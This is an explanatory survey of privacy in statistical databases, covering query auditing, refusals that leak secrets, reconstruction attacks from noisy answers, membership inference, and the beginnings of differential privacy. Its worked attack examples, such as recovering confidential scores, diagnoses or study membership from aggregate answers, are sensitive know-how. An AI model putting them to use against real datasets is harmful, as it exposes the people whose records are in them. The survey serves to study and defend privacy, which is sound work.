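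Fixed noise in numerical records causes bias when researchers use the altered values to choose a group. If high salaries are rarer than low ones, noise will have raised the figures of many people recorded as earning $150,000, and the group's true average will be lower. The noise also makes relationships between attributes look weaker. In an example from Adam and Wortmann, the noise varies as much as the original attribute. If people who are ten points above average on that attribute are really six points above average on another, the altered data will put them only three points above. Adding noise to the answers largely avoids this problem because the computer still chooses the group by the true values.

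Adding noise to the answers has its own problem with groups of zero or one. Beck's method always returns 0 when nobody fits, so an empty group can reveal that Mr. X does not have some illness. The keeper can set a minimum amount of noise for every count, but then the answers to rewordings of a question are no longer correlated, which makes it easier to remove the noise by averaging. Telling researchers how accurate an answer is can also be risky. With random sample queries, the error in a count depends on the size of the group, so someone who knows the sampling probability p can work out the true count from the published margin of error.

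No single method could prevent both exact and partial compromise, so Adam and Wortmann agreed with the statistician Tore Dalenius, who had argued in 1977 that a keeper could eliminate disclosure only by eliminating statistics. They recommended the more modest goal of preventing exact compromise and making a snooper ask many independent questions to get a good estimate. The keeper had to decide what counted as "many" and "good", and there was no general theorem on how much noise was necessary until 2003.

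## Auditing past questions, and what refusals reveal, 1982–2006

Noise makes every answer less accurate, including answers to harmless questions, while query auditing keeps answers exact. The database's keeper logs each user's questions and refuses a new one only if its answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal something confidential. In the first proposals, a person would have read the logs. *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases* (Chin and Ozsoyoglu, 1982) turned the check into a calculation, known as Audit Expert, that a computer could do before each answer.

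### Questions as equations

Audit Expert works on sums. The total for a group gives a linear equation whose unknowns are the confidential values. *Auditing user queries in dynamic statistical databases* (Shieh and Lin, 1999) illustrates this with four students whose individual scores are confidential.

| Student | Sex | Home | Department | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | New York | Computer science | 82 |
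| 2 | M | Washington | Mechanical engineering | 75 |
| 3 | M | Washington | Computer science | 71 |
| 4 | F | New York | Computer science | 83 |

Suppose a user asks for the total score of the students from New York. The answer is 165, which gives the user the equation x₁ + x₄ = 165. The auditor stores the question as a row with a 1 for each student in the group and a 0 for everyone else:

(1, 0, 0, 1)

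The user then asks for the computer science total, whose row is (1, 0, 1, 1). Subtracting the first row from the second leaves (0, 0, 1, 0). The single 1 means that the user could work out one student's score, in this case by subtracting 165 from 236 to get 71 for student 3. The auditor therefore refuses the second question.

A user can add, subtract and multiply answers in any way, so the auditor has to consider every possible combination of rows. It can do this without trying each one by using the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, which reduces the rows to a form in which any value the user could work out appears as a row with a single 1.

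Some questions add nothing to what the user knows. If the auditor has given the totals for New York and for all four students, the user can already find the total for Washington by subtraction, so the auditor can answer that question without storing a new row. A database with n records never needs more than n − 1 rows, because n independent equations would reveal every value. Chin and Ozsoyoglu could therefore store a history of any length in limited space.

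Auditing also catches attacks that get past a limit on the overlap between questions. In the grid attack on Dodd's salary, an auditor would answer the first four questions and refuse the fifth. Adam and Wortmann cite Denning's point that a user must know exactly who is in each group to do this kind of calculation, which is rare in practice. Some of the auditor's refusals are therefore unnecessary.

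### What the equations miss

Audit Expert protects only against exact compromise. If the highest possible score is 100 and two students' scores total 199, the auditor would still release the total, even though it reveals that each student scored at least 99.

The auditor also allows questions about groups of two, so student 1 can subtract her own score from the New York total to get student 4's. If the keeper enters her knowledge as an extra row, (1, 0, 0, 0), the auditor will refuse to give her that total. But this works only for facts the keeper knows she has, and Adam and Wortmann rated the method's robustness to outside knowledge as very low.

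The order of the questions matters too. If someone asks for the New York total first, the auditor can still release the totals for Washington and for all four students. If someone asks for the computer science total first, the auditor must then refuse both the New York total, which would reveal student 3's score, and the total for everyone, which would reveal student 2's. A keeper might want to plan ahead and choose the set of answers that releases the most information. Chin and Ozsoyoglu proved that finding this set is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the database grows.

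### Time and storage

According to Adam and Wortmann, the time Audit Expert takes to check a question grows with the square of the number of records. That means roughly a million steps for 1,000 records and a trillion for a million records, so they considered Audit Expert suitable only for small databases.

The check takes much less computation if every question covers a continuous range, such as everyone aged 40 to 50. Chin and colleagues showed in 1984 that the time then grows only in proportion to the number of records, as long as there have been fewer questions than records. However, limiting questions to ranges isn't enough to protect the data. In *OLAP Means On-Line Anti-Privacy* (2003), Wang, Wijesekera and Jajodia studied business systems in which analysts explore data through ranges of several attributes, and found that a snooper can build a tracker from ranges. With two attributes,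 four range questions are enough to work out a forbidden total, provided that the minimum group size is no more than a ninth of the database. These systems answer large questions within seconds, and Wang and colleagues judged that auditing each question as it arrived would make them too slow.

The keeper can avoid the delay by deciding in advance which questions to answer. *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise* reports that Audit Expert needs much less time and storage in this static mode and can then handle large databases. However, researchers can no longer ask whatever occurs to them.

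Changes to the records can also reveal a student's score. Suppose the auditor releases the total for all four students, 311, and student 2 then leaves. If a user asks for the total again, the answer is 236, and the difference is student 2's score of 75. The auditor can detect this only if it has kept a column for student 2. Without that column, both questions become (1, 1, 1), and the second looks like a harmless repeat.

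The auditor therefore has to keep records of people who have left the database, and the stored history can grow without limit even if the database stays the same size. Shieh and Lin found that the auditor can safely delete a set of people from this history once all of them have left and no stored question links them to anyone who remains. They also saved space by using a single column for people who always appear in the same questions.

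### Users who pool their answers

An auditor that keeps a separate history for each user can't protect against collusion. One user can ask for the New York total and another for the computer science total. Each history contains a single harmless question, but the two users can combine their answers to work out student 3's score. One person with two accounts can do the same.

The keeper can instead treat all users as one and keep a single history. This stops the attack, but every answer limits what everyone else can learn. A department head may be refused the total for computer science because a stranger once asked about New York. The refusal also reveals that somebody has asked a related question. And since 10,000 independent totals would reveal every value in a database of 10,000 records, the keeper can release at most 9,999. If 10,000 users share the history, that is an average of less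 than one new total each.

A malicious user could also ask questions just to block those of other people. Adam and Wortmann doubted that auditing was practical, partly because a keeper could not feasibly account for collusion, but they thought it was too early to rule it out.

### Yes-or-no data

Audit Expert assumes that a confidential value could be any number. If it can only be 0 or 1, as with a diagnosis, a user can deduce more from the same equations. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example with four unknowns:

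w + x + y = 1

y + z = 1

x + z = 1

If the unknowns can be any numbers, the user can't solve for any of them. The last two equations show that x and y are equal, but they could both be 0.3 or any other number. If the unknowns are diagnoses, each either 0 or 1, x and y can't both be 1, because the first total would then be at least 2. They must both be 0, so w and z are both 1. Audit Expert would have allowed all three questions, even though the answers reveal four people's diagnoses.

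To audit data like this, the keeper must check whether anyone has the same value in every combination of 0s and 1s that fits the answers. For 50 patients there are more than a quadrillion combinations. Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan proved in *Auditing Boolean Attributes* (2000) that this problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, even if every question selects patients by ranges of two attributes, such as age 40 to 50 and income $30,000 to $60,000.

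They also found an efficient method for ranges of a single attribute. This case is easier because the keeper can order the patients by age and keep a running total of those who are ill. The number of ill patients aged 40 to 50 is then the difference between two running totals. Each patient raises the running total by either 0 or 1, and computers can solve systems of such differences quickly. Jonsson and Krokhin (2008) later identified every class of statistical question that a computer can audit efficiently for values of this kind. All the other classes are intractable if a conjecture about the difficulty of constraint problems is true.

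For harder questions, Kleinberg and colleagues offered a cautious approximation in which the auditor checks whether every patient has a partner with the opposite diagnosis who appears in exactly the same questions. If so, swapping the two diagnoses would leave every answer unchanged, so no user can tell which partner is ill. This check keeps the data secure, but the auditor may refuse questions that are safe.

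Shmatikov concludes that an auditor of yes-or-no data, such as whether each person is ill, should also consider the actual values. If it checked only whether an answer could ever reveal something, it would have to refuse every count, because a count would reveal everyone's status if the whole group were ill. By looking at the data, it could release a count of 1 for a group of two, which doesn't show who is ill, and refuse a count of 2. But its refusals would then depend on the confidential data.

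### When the refusal gives the answer

An auditor can either examine questions that the keeper has already answered, to find out whether they revealed anything, or check each new question and refuse the dangerous ones. Nabar, Kenthapadi and colleagues (2008), in *A Survey of Query Auditing Techniques for Data Privacy*, note that researchers hoped to extend methods for detecting disclosures so that they could also prevent them. This is unsafe in some cases because users can learn from refusals.

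Answers to questions about maximums can reveal individual values. Suppose the highest score of students A and B is 9, and the highest score of A and C is 4. A scored at most 4, so B must have scored 9. The 4 could belong to either A or C. Kleinberg and colleagues turned this reasoning into an efficient test that finds every value a set of maximums reveals. The test is correct for questions that the keeper has already answered.

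Now suppose an auditor uses such a test to decide whether to answer. There are five students, and a user asks for the highest score among them. The answer is 10. The user then asks for the highest score among the first four. There are two possibilities:

- If one of the first four has a 10, the true answer is 10. The fifth student could have any score up to 10, so the answer reveals nobody's score and the auditor gives it.
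- If none of the first four has a 10, the true answer is lower, say 8. That would show that the fifth student has the 10, so the auditor refuses.

The auditor refuses only in the second case, so a user who knows how it works can conclude from the refusal that the fifth student's score is 10, which is the fact the refusal was meant to protect. A language model's refusal can similarly reveal a hidden instruction.

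If only one student has the top score, a snooper can identify that student by leaving out each of the five in turn, because the auditor will refuse when the top scorer is missing.

Combining different kinds of question can reveal even more. In an example that Shmatikov credits to Kobbi Nissim, a user learns that three values add up to 15, then asks for the largest, and the auditor refuses. If the largest were above 5, the auditor would answer, because the user couldn't tell which of the three values it was. The user can therefore infer from the refusal that the largest is exactly 5, which means that all three are 5.

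Refusals can also help a snooper narrow down values. In another of Nissim's examples, values lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor refuses any answer that would reveal a value to within 1. A user asks for the sum of the first two values, and the auditor refuses. The user can infer that both are very close to 0 or both are very close to 100, because only then would the sum reveal either value to within 1. The user then asks for the sum of the second and third values, and the auditor answers 50. The second value can't be near 100, so the first two are near 0 and the third is near 50. The auditor failed because it checked the new question only against earlier answers and didn't account for what the user had learned from the refusal.

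### Simulatable auditing

Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim introduced a solution in 2005, and later published it in a journal as Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2013), in *Denials leak information*. They require the auditor to decide without using any information that the user doesn't have. The decision may depend on the earlier questions q₁ to qₜ, their answers a₁ to aₜ, and the new question:

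decision = f(q₁, …, qₜ, a₁, …, aₜ, qₜ₊₁)

This formula depends on the confidential records only through answers the user has already seen. An auditor like this is called simulatable, because a program with no access to the database could simulate its decisions. The user could run that program to find out in advance whether the auditor would refuse, so the refusal itself leaks no information.

To meet this requirement, the auditor has to check every database that fits the earlier answers, not only the real one, and refuse if the new answer would reveal a value in any of them. In the example with five students, the first four might all have scored below 10, so the auditor refuses to give their highest score even when one of them does have a 10 and the answer would be harmless. The user learns nothing from the refusal, because the auditor would have refused either way.

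The auditor needs to test only a few of the infinitely many possible scores, because whether a new maximum would reveal someone's score depends only on how it compares with the earlier maximums. The auditor can test each earlier answer and one number from each gap between them. Here it could test 10 and 8, and it would refuse because an answer of 8 would reveal someone's score.

Kenthapadi and colleagues showed that an auditor can handle questions about maximums in this way and prevent exact compromise. Audit Expert already meets the requirement for sums of unrestricted numbers. It checks only which people are in each group, so their values don't affect its decision. A user who has asked for the New York total can predict that the auditor will refuse the computer science total, so the refusal reveals nothing about the scores.

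They then extended the idea to partial compromise of sums. Under their definition, the data are not safe if the answers change too much the probability that any given value lies in any given small interval.

Suppose salaries are equally likely to fall anywhere from $0 to $100,000, and the keeper divides this range into ten equal intervals. Each salary starts with a 10% chance of being in the top interval. If two employees earn a total of $190,000, both must earn at least $90,000, so the chance rises to 100%. If they earn a total of $100,000, either could still earn any amount in the range, and the chance stays at 10%.

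The auditor can't use the real total to decide whether to answer, because users could then learn from its refusals. Instead, it generates many random sets of salaries that fit the earlier answers and calculates the total each would produce. It refuses if too many of these totals would change the probabilities by too much. It would refuse to give the total for two employees, since most possible totals would rule out some salaries. It would normally allow a first question about the total for 1,000 employees, since that total reveals very little about any one of them. The method depends on assumptions about how the salaries are distributed, so a user with better information could still learn more than the keeper intended.

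### The price in refusals

A user whose second question is about four of the five students has five possible groups to choose from. If one student alone has the top score, an auditor that looks at the real scores refuses the question for only one of those groups, while a simulatable auditor refuses it for all five. Both auditors also refuse to give any single student's score. A simulatable auditor can still answer a second question about any two or three students, because the 10 could then belong to at least two people whatever the answer is.

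In *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing*, Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006) showed that an auditor for sums can answer most questions about a large database. A total over many records rarely isolates one person until the number of independent answers becomes large compared with the number of records. But the ceiling of n − 1 independent totals still applies, and a popular database could reach it if the auditor keeps a single history for all users. Nabar and colleagues also developed efficient auditors for maximums, and for mixtures of maximums and minimums.

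The alternative is to let refusals leak information and keep track of what users learn from them. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (Lu, Vaidya and colleagues, 2014) describes an auditor that works out everything a user could infer from each refusal and combines this with the earlier answers when it checks the next question. The method covers sums, maximums, minimums and deviations, but the auditor must solve a series of optimization problems.

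In Nissim's example with values from 0 to 100, an auditor with this record could deduce that the first two values are both near 0 or both near 100, and that an answer of 50 to the next question would reveal all three values. In the example with five students, a record of past refusals would not be enough, because the first refusal already reveals that the fifth student has a 10. To prevent that, the auditor has to check what a refusal would reveal before it refuses.

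## Rebuilding a database from many noisy answers, 2003–2008

An auditor that gives exact answers must stop after at most n − 1 independent totals, so a keeper who wants to answer more questions has to add noise. Designers in the 1980s tested their noise against particular attacks, such as trackers and averaging, and could not rule out better ones. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* that, whatever method of adding noise the keeper uses, a snooper can work out nearly every record in the database if the keeper answers enough questions accurately enough. Researchers call this a reconstruction attack.

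In this model, each of n people has one secret bit, such as 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. A question picks out a group, and the true answer is the number of 1s in it. The database keeper may change each answer in any way, by up to e. The snooper knows e and who is in each group.

Real records contain more than one bit, but the snooper may already know the rest. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) therefore divides each record into identifying information that the snooper knows, such as age and address, and one secret bit. The snooper chooses which attribute to treat as the secret bit, so the same attack works on any yes-or-no attribute.

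### Asking every possible question

There are 2ⁿ possible groups of n people, counting the empty one. Suppose the snooper asks about all of them and then searches for a list of secrets that fits, meaning that every total it implies is within e of the keeper's answer. At least one list fits, because the true one does. The snooper may find a different one, but Dinur and Nissim proved that it is wrong about at most 4e people. The proof takes five steps:

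1. Consider the people who are ill but whom the guess lists as healthy. The snooper doesn't know who they are, but has asked about every group, including this one.
2. If this group has s members, the true answer is s, and the guess implies an answer of 0.
3. The keeper's answer is within e of s, because the keeper never exceeds the error limit. It is also within e of 0, because the guess fits. So s is at most 2e.
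4. By the same argument, the guess lists at most 2e healthy people as ill.
5. The guess is therefore wrong about at most 4e people.

Here is an example with six patients and an error of at most 1, so that the limit is four wrong bits.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Guess with five wrong bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guess with four wrong bits | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

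One of the snooper's 64 questions is about A, B and C. All three are ill, so the keeper must answer 2, 3 or 4. The guess with five wrong bits gives a total of 0, which is more than 1 away from each of these answers, so the snooper can eliminate it. Every guess with five wrong bits fails this way, because at least three of its mistakes must be in the same direction.

The answers may not rule out the guess with four wrong bits. Its total for any group differs from the true total by at most 2, so the keeper can always give an answer within 1 of both.

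A snooper who may be wrong about four patients out of six has learned very little, but the result is much more serious for large databases. If a hospital has 10,000 patients and every answer is within 500, or 5% of the total, the snooper is wrong about at most 2,000 of them, so at least 80% of the guesses are right, compared with about 50% for tossing a coin. *What is Aggregate?* (2021), a draft textbook chapter, shows that to keep the snooper below 60%, the keeper must give at least one answer that is off by a tenth of the database, here 1,000 patients, which is too inaccurate for most uses.

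Nobody can ask 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ questions, a number with 3,011 digits. But a keeper could in effect answer them all by publishing an altered table from which researchers can calculate the answer to any question. Dwork and Yekhanin (2008), in *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms*, recall that many statisticians had hoped for such a table and were disappointed by the theorem, which implies that no table can be accurate for every question and also hide the records.

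### Asking a few questions per person

Dinur and Nissim also found an attack that a computer can carry out in a reasonable time:

1. The snooper chooses each group at random, by tossing a coin for every person to decide whether to include them.
2. The snooper looks for a number between 0 and 1 for each person, such that the totals for all the groups are within e of the keeper's answers.
3. The snooper rounds each number to 0 or 1.

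Because step 2 allows fractions, the snooper doesn't have to try every combination of 0s and 1s. A computer can find the fractions by linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy many linear inequalities. The original attack needed on the order of n(log n)² questions, and later proofs reduced this to a fixed multiple of n.

To see why so few questions are enough, suppose a guess is wrong about m people. A random group includes about half of them, and each one moves the guess's total up or down by 1 compared with the true total. These changes partly cancel, like wins and losses in a series of coin tosses, so the typical gap between the two totals is about

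√m/2

If most of the mistakes are in the same direction, the gap is usually larger. The question rules out the guess if the gap is more than 2e.

For example, suppose the error is at most 5 and a guess is wrong about 1,000 of the hospital's 10,000 patients. The typical gap is about 16, and about half of random questions produce a gap of more than 10, which rules out the guess. The chance that 20 random questions all fail to rule it out is about one in a million.

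The snooper has to eliminate every bad guess, though, and each additional patient doubles the number of possible guesses. A number of questions proportional to n is still enough, because each question cuts a bad guess's chance of remaining by at least a fixed proportion. *What is Aggregate?* proves this with 20n questions, each of which has at least a 1 in 10 chance of eliminating any particular guess with 256e² or more wrong bits. The chance that such a guess remains after all 20n questions is less than 1 in 2²ⁿ. Since there are only 2ⁿ guesses, the chance that any bad one remains is less than 1 in 2ⁿ. The fractions that linear programming finds require a slightly more careful argument.

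### The square-root threshold

The number of wrong bits therefore grows with the square of the error. If e is much smaller than √n, then e² is much smaller than n, and the snooper recovers almost everyone's secret. If e is close to √n, the limit on wrong bits is larger than the number of bits in the database, so the snooper is not guaranteed to recover any of them.

The constant 256 is larger than it needs to be. Dwork and Yekhanin replaced the random groups with a fixed set of carefully chosen ones, which gives better figures and a simpler proof. One version of their method divides the people into two sides in n different ways and compares the number of 1s on each side. With four patients, the comparisons are:

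- A, B, C and D against nobody
- A and B against C and D
- A and C against B and D
- A and D against B and C

Suppose everyone except B is ill. The differences are 3, −1, 1 and 1. To find A's secret, the snooper averages them and gets 4/4 = 1. To find B's, the snooper first reverses the sign wherever B is on the second side, which gives 3, −1, −1 and −1. The average is then 0. This works because any two patients are on the same side in exactly half the comparisons, so everyone else's values cancel out.

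If each count is off by at most e, each difference is off by at most 2e. These errors could add up to a large error for one patient, but not for many at once, because the squared errors in the patients' averages add up to at most 4e². Rounding gives the wrong bit only if a patient's average is off by at least 1/2, which adds at least 1/4 to that total, so the snooper is wrong about at most 16e² patients. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* (Dwork, Smith and colleagues, 2017) gives this limit, which leads to the following figures for 10,000 patients.

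| Largest error in any count | Patients the snooper gets wrong, at most | Share right, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 99.8% |
| 2 | 64 | 99.4% |
| 5 | 400 | 96% |
| 7.7 | 949 | 90.5% |
| 15 | 3,600 | 64% |

The square-root threshold describes how the necessary noise grows with the database, not the exact amount any one database needs. For 10,000 patients, the square root is 100, but this guarantee is already no better than tossing a coin once the error reaches 18. A fixed amount of noise protects a database less as it grows. If the error is at most 10 and the snooper can ask a few questions per patient, the guaranteed share is 84% for 10,000 patients and 99.8% for a million.

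In practice, the attacker often does much better than the proofs guarantee. In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, Cohen and Nissim (2018) simulated attacks on a database of 100 records (the square root of 100 is 10). They added bell-curve noise to each answer and gave the attacker 2,550 random questions. On average, the attack recovered at least 99% of the bits until the noise's standard deviation reached 5, and at least 95% until it reached 7. The proofs guarantee nothing for noise this large because they allow the keeper to choose the errors that most hinder the attacker, whereas random errors largely cancel over thousands of questions. A laptop solved each linear program in less than four seconds.

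The square root is also roughly the size of ordinary sampling error. If the hospital's 10,000 patients are a sample from a larger population in which half have an illness, chance alone makes the number of ill patients vary by about 50. A researcher studying that population would hardly notice an extra error of 5, but an error that small lets a snooper recover 96% of the records. Still, an error of √n is a small share of a large database: 1% for 10,000 people and 0.1% for a million.

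### How much noise is enough

Dinur and Nissim also proved that their threshold is close to the best possible. In their example, each person's secret is the result of a coin toss, and the keeper answers every question with half the size of the group. The true count rarely differs from this by more than √n times a factor that grows slowly with n, and when it does, the keeper gives the true count. The answers therefore stay within an error slightly above √n and almost never reveal anything. Such a database would be useless in practice, but it shows that no attack can succeed against every keeper whose error is that large.

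Their other, more practical positive result is that an attacker with time for only T questions can't average away noise somewhat larger than √T. As with the repeated questions of the 1980s, averaging T answers divides random noise by √T. One person's secret changes each answer by at most 1, so it stays hidden if the noise is still well above 1 after averaging. For 100 questions, √T is 10, while √n for the hospital is 100. A keeper who answers far fewer than n questions can therefore use much less noise than √n. Dinur and Nissim's proof requires noise larger than √T by a factor that grows slowly with n.

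Later work found little room to improve the fast attack. Choromanski and Malkin (2012), in *The Power of the Dinur-Nissim Algorithm*, extended it from bits to larger numbers and to many other kinds of weighted sums. They also constructed a database and a way of answering questions about it such that any snooper who fixes a reasonable number of questions in advance gets nearly e² bits wrong. The attack's error is within a factor of about log n of this limit.

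Some uncertainty remains even if the snooper can ask without limit. Filmus, Moran and Nesterova (2026), in *Optimal Reconstruction from Linear Queries*, studied secrets that can be any d numbers, with questions scaled so that the squares of their weights add up to 1. If every answer may be off by δ, the best guarantee a snooper can get is a distance from the truth of

√(2d/(d + 1)) × δ

This is about 1.4δ when d is large. Getting close to it takes a number of questions that grows exponentially with d.

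### When some answers are completely wrong

A keeper might try to defeat these attacks by answering most questions accurately and a few with nonsense. A single wildly wrong answer is enough to break the linear program of 2003, because no list of secrets will fit that answer. *The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding* (Dwork, McSherry and Talwar, 2007) instead uses a program that finds the guess with the smallest sum of absolute differences between the totals it implies and the keeper's answers.

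A few wild answers have little effect on which value makes this sum smallest. If a keeper answers the same question with 49, 50, 51 and 900, the average is 262.5, but any number from 50 to 51 gives the smallest sum of differences.

In each question of this attack, the snooper asks for the sum of everyone's bits, with each bit multiplied by a random number from a bell curve. Dwork, McSherry and Talwar proved that the attack works even if up to about 23.9% of the answers are arbitrary, as long as the errors in the rest are well below √n.

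The figure of 23.9% comes from the keeper's best strategy, which is to steer the program towards a false database, or decoy. Over many questions, the differences between the true totals and the decoy's totals follow a bell curve. The keeper gives the decoy's total on the questions where the two differ most, and the true total on the rest. The program returns the decoy only if the differences on the falsified questions add up to more than all the others. In a bell curve, the largest 23.9% of the differences make up half of their sum. A keeper who can falsify more answers than this can make the program return almost any database.

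To do this, the keeper must know the snooper's questions before choosing which answers to falsify. If the keeper chooses without looking at them, the attack tolerates false answers to just under half of the questions. If the false answers are random and equally likely to be too high or too low, almost all of them can be wild. The snooper may need a great many questions, however. In the proof, the number per person grows roughly as

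2π/(0.239 − ρ)³

where ρ is the share of false answers. At 13.9% this is about 6,300 questions per person. The same threshold applies if the weights are all 1 or −1, and *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) uses that version in one of its proofs.

A slower attack, which searches every possible database, can tolerate false answers to just under half of the questions, even if the keeper has seen the questions. No attack can do better in general, because a keeper could answer half of the questions from the true database and half from a copy with every bit reversed, and the snooper couldn't tell which database was the true one. The snooper would still know that one of the two was correct. Dwork, McSherry and Talwar proved a general version of this. If at least a third of the answers are accurate, for example, the snooper can list three databases, at least one of which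 is close to the true one.

All these attacks need about n questions before they reveal anything, and then they reveal nearly everything. Dwork and Yekhanin also designed an attack that finds one person's bit at a time. The number of questions it needs for each bit doesn't depend on the size of the database. It works even when just under half of the answers are false, and it takes little computing time.

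The snooper wants to ask a question that gives weight only to the target, but the keeper might answer it falsely. Instead, the snooper asks a series of random-looking questions, divides each answer by a prime number p, and keeps the remainder. The snooper chooses the questions so that the true remainders follow a quadratic curve whose value at zero is the answer to the question about the target. Two different quadratics can agree at no more than two points, so only one can fit more than half of the answers to within small errors. The snooper finds that curve and takes its value at zero.

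If 40% of the answers are false, a prime of 2,003 is large enough. The snooper then asks 2,002 questions about the target, whether the database has 10,000 records or 10 million, and finds the right bit at least three times out of four. Repeating the attack and taking the majority result makes it more reliable.

This attack's weakness is that it needs the other answers to be extremely accurate. In this example, they can be off by at most 13, although a single person can change an answer by up to 2,002. Dwork and Yekhanin acknowledge that a keeper could escape the theorem by reversing one person's bit and answering everything else exactly. The 2007 attack tolerates small errors spread over all the answers much better.

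### What the theorems assume

These attacks require many varied questions, so the theorems do not cover a keeper who answers only a few questions or only certain kinds. For example, a keeper who answers only questions such as "How many patients under 40 are ill?", with a different age each time, can protect the data with much less noise than √n. But the groups counted do not have to be perfectly random. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* notes that questions about ordinary combinations of attributes can be enough, such as how many people have blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August.

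A snooper can get around a limit on questions per user by choosing all the questions in advance and dividing them among accomplices. Dwork, Smith and colleagues therefore treat a group of colluding users as one attacker.

The snooper must also know enough identifying information to say who is in each group. Dwork, McSherry and Talwar describe a way around this using hash functions, which turn a record's contents into random-looking codes. A snooper can use the codes to define groups and learn the secret bit that belongs to each set of codes, without knowing whose it is. If the snooper later learns enough about a patient to calculate her codes, he can use them to look up her secret bit. The query language must be flexible enough to calculate the codes, which a cautious keeper might not allow.

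The 2003 attacks also assume that no answer is off by more than a known limit. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) stresses this assumption and points out that the theory does not mean a snooper can uniquely reconstruct every database. The surviving guess in the example with six patients confirms the second point. But the snooper doesn't need a unique solution when the error is small, because every database that fits the answers is then close to the true one.

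The 2007 program works without a limit on errors, which makes the limit less important. The 2003 program needs one, but the bell-curve noise in Cohen and Nissim's simulations had no strict limit, so they had to guess. With a limit of 2.5 standard deviations and 2,250 questions or more, the program found no solution in at least 90% of the runs. At 3 standard deviations it always found one, but looser limits made the results less accurate.

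The theorems do not require any pattern in the secrets, so reconstruction works even if the secrets are unrelated to everything else in the records. It therefore reveals facts about the particular people in the database. By contrast, a snooper who learns from a database that smoking causes cancer can make a better guess about any smoker, including people who aren't in the database. Reconstruction does require every answer to be a known sum of the secrets plus an error.

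### Why blocking reconstruction does not guarantee privacy

A database keeper can defeat every reconstruction attack and still expose many people. Suppose the hospital picks 2,000 of its 10,000 patients at random, answers every question using only their records, and multiplies each count by five. The answers are quite accurate. If 5,000 patients are ill, the estimate is typically off by about 100, or 2%.

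The answers contain no information about the other 8,000 patients. A snooper who learns the secrets of all 2,000 people in the sample can only guess the rest, and will get about half of them wrong. That is about 4,000 mistakes, or 40% of the database, so the reconstruction fails the usual standard of 90% accuracy. But the hospital has effectively published the records of 2,000 patients without their consent. *What is Aggregate?* uses this example to show that the fast attack is close to the best possible and that resisting it is a poor test of privacy.

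Dwork, Smith and colleagues respond to the defense that weak protection will hurt only a few people. They say that a database keeper who accepts that risk can release a random sample, which is simple and has well-understood accuracy. Any other keeper needs a guarantee that covers each person.

Attackers can also do harm without recovering anyone's secret bit. In a tracing attack, also called membership inference, the attacker already has a person's data and wants to know whether the database includes that person. If the database lists an abortion clinic's patients, being in it is itself a secret. In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed how to do this with genetic studies that published only how common each variant was among their participants. An attacker who has someone's DNA checks whether it is closer to the study's figures than to those of the general population. The difference for each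 variant is tiny, but a study may publish figures for a very large number of variants, and together they can reveal whether the person took part. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust responded by restricting access to such statistics.

Tracing can still work when the noise is greater than √n and reconstruction is impossible. An attacker can trace only the patients in the hospital's sample, a fifth of the total. But according to the survey by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, under fairly general conditions any method that answers as accurately as the sample also exposes people to tracing.

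## Differential privacy and attacks on working statistical systems, 2006–2026

*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, a 2006 paper by Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith, introduced what researchers now call differential privacy. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can change the probabilities of a database's answers. This guarantee covers everyone in the database, including the few whom a random sample would expose. If Mr. X's record has almost no effect on what the hospital's computer is likely to answer, a snooper can't learn much about him from his record being there.

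The definition compares any two databases, D and D′, that are the same except for one person's record. A randomized method of answering questions, M, is differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

ε (epsilon) measures how much leakage differential privacy allows. If ε is 0.1, changing one record can make an answer at most 1.105 times as likely. The limit rises to 2.72 times when ε is 1 and to about 22,000 times when ε is 10.

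Suppose a snooper knows every other patient's record and thinks there is a 50% chance that Mr. X has schizophrenia. With an ε of 0.1, the answers can't raise that figure above 52.5%. With an ε of 1, they could raise it to 73%, and with an ε of 10, to more than 99.99%. The guarantee therefore limits partial as well as exact compromise, and the keeper doesn't have to guess what the snooper already knows.

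### Noise for a single count

The usual way to protect a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, a curve with a sharp peak at zero that falls away equally on both sides. The probability density of noise of size x is

e^(−|x|/b) / (2b)

where b, the scale, is also the average size of the error. One patient can change a count by at most 1, and moving this curve sideways by 1 changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/b). The keeper therefore sets b to 1/ε.

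With an ε of 0.1, the scale is 10. Suppose a snooper asks how many people fit Mr. X's description and have schizophrenia, and the answer is 7. The noise is 7 if the true count is 0, and 6 if it is 1. Noise of 6 is 1.105 times as likely as noise of 7, so the snooper has learned very little. A researcher who asks how many of the hospital's 10,000 patients smoke will get an answer within 30 of the truth about 95% of the time.

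Sums need more noise because one person can change them by more. If the keeper caps salaries at $200,000, the noise in a salary total needs a scale of $200,000/ε, however many people the total covers.

### How budgets add up

Each answer leaks a little, and the simplest way to account for the combined leak is to add up the ε of every answer. The total is the privacy budget. A keeper who wants to release 100 counts under a budget of 1 can allow each count an ε of 0.01, which means noise with a scale of 100. That much noise is tolerable in a count of 3,000 smokers but makes a count of 40 patients with a disease useless.

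Simple addition assumes the worst case, in which every answer points the snooper in the same direction. In practice some answers make a guess look more likely and others make it look less likely. Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan used this in 2010 to prove a rule known as advanced composition. If each of k answers has a leakage of ε₀, the total is

ε₀ √(2k ln(1/δ)) + k ε₀ (e^ε₀ − 1)

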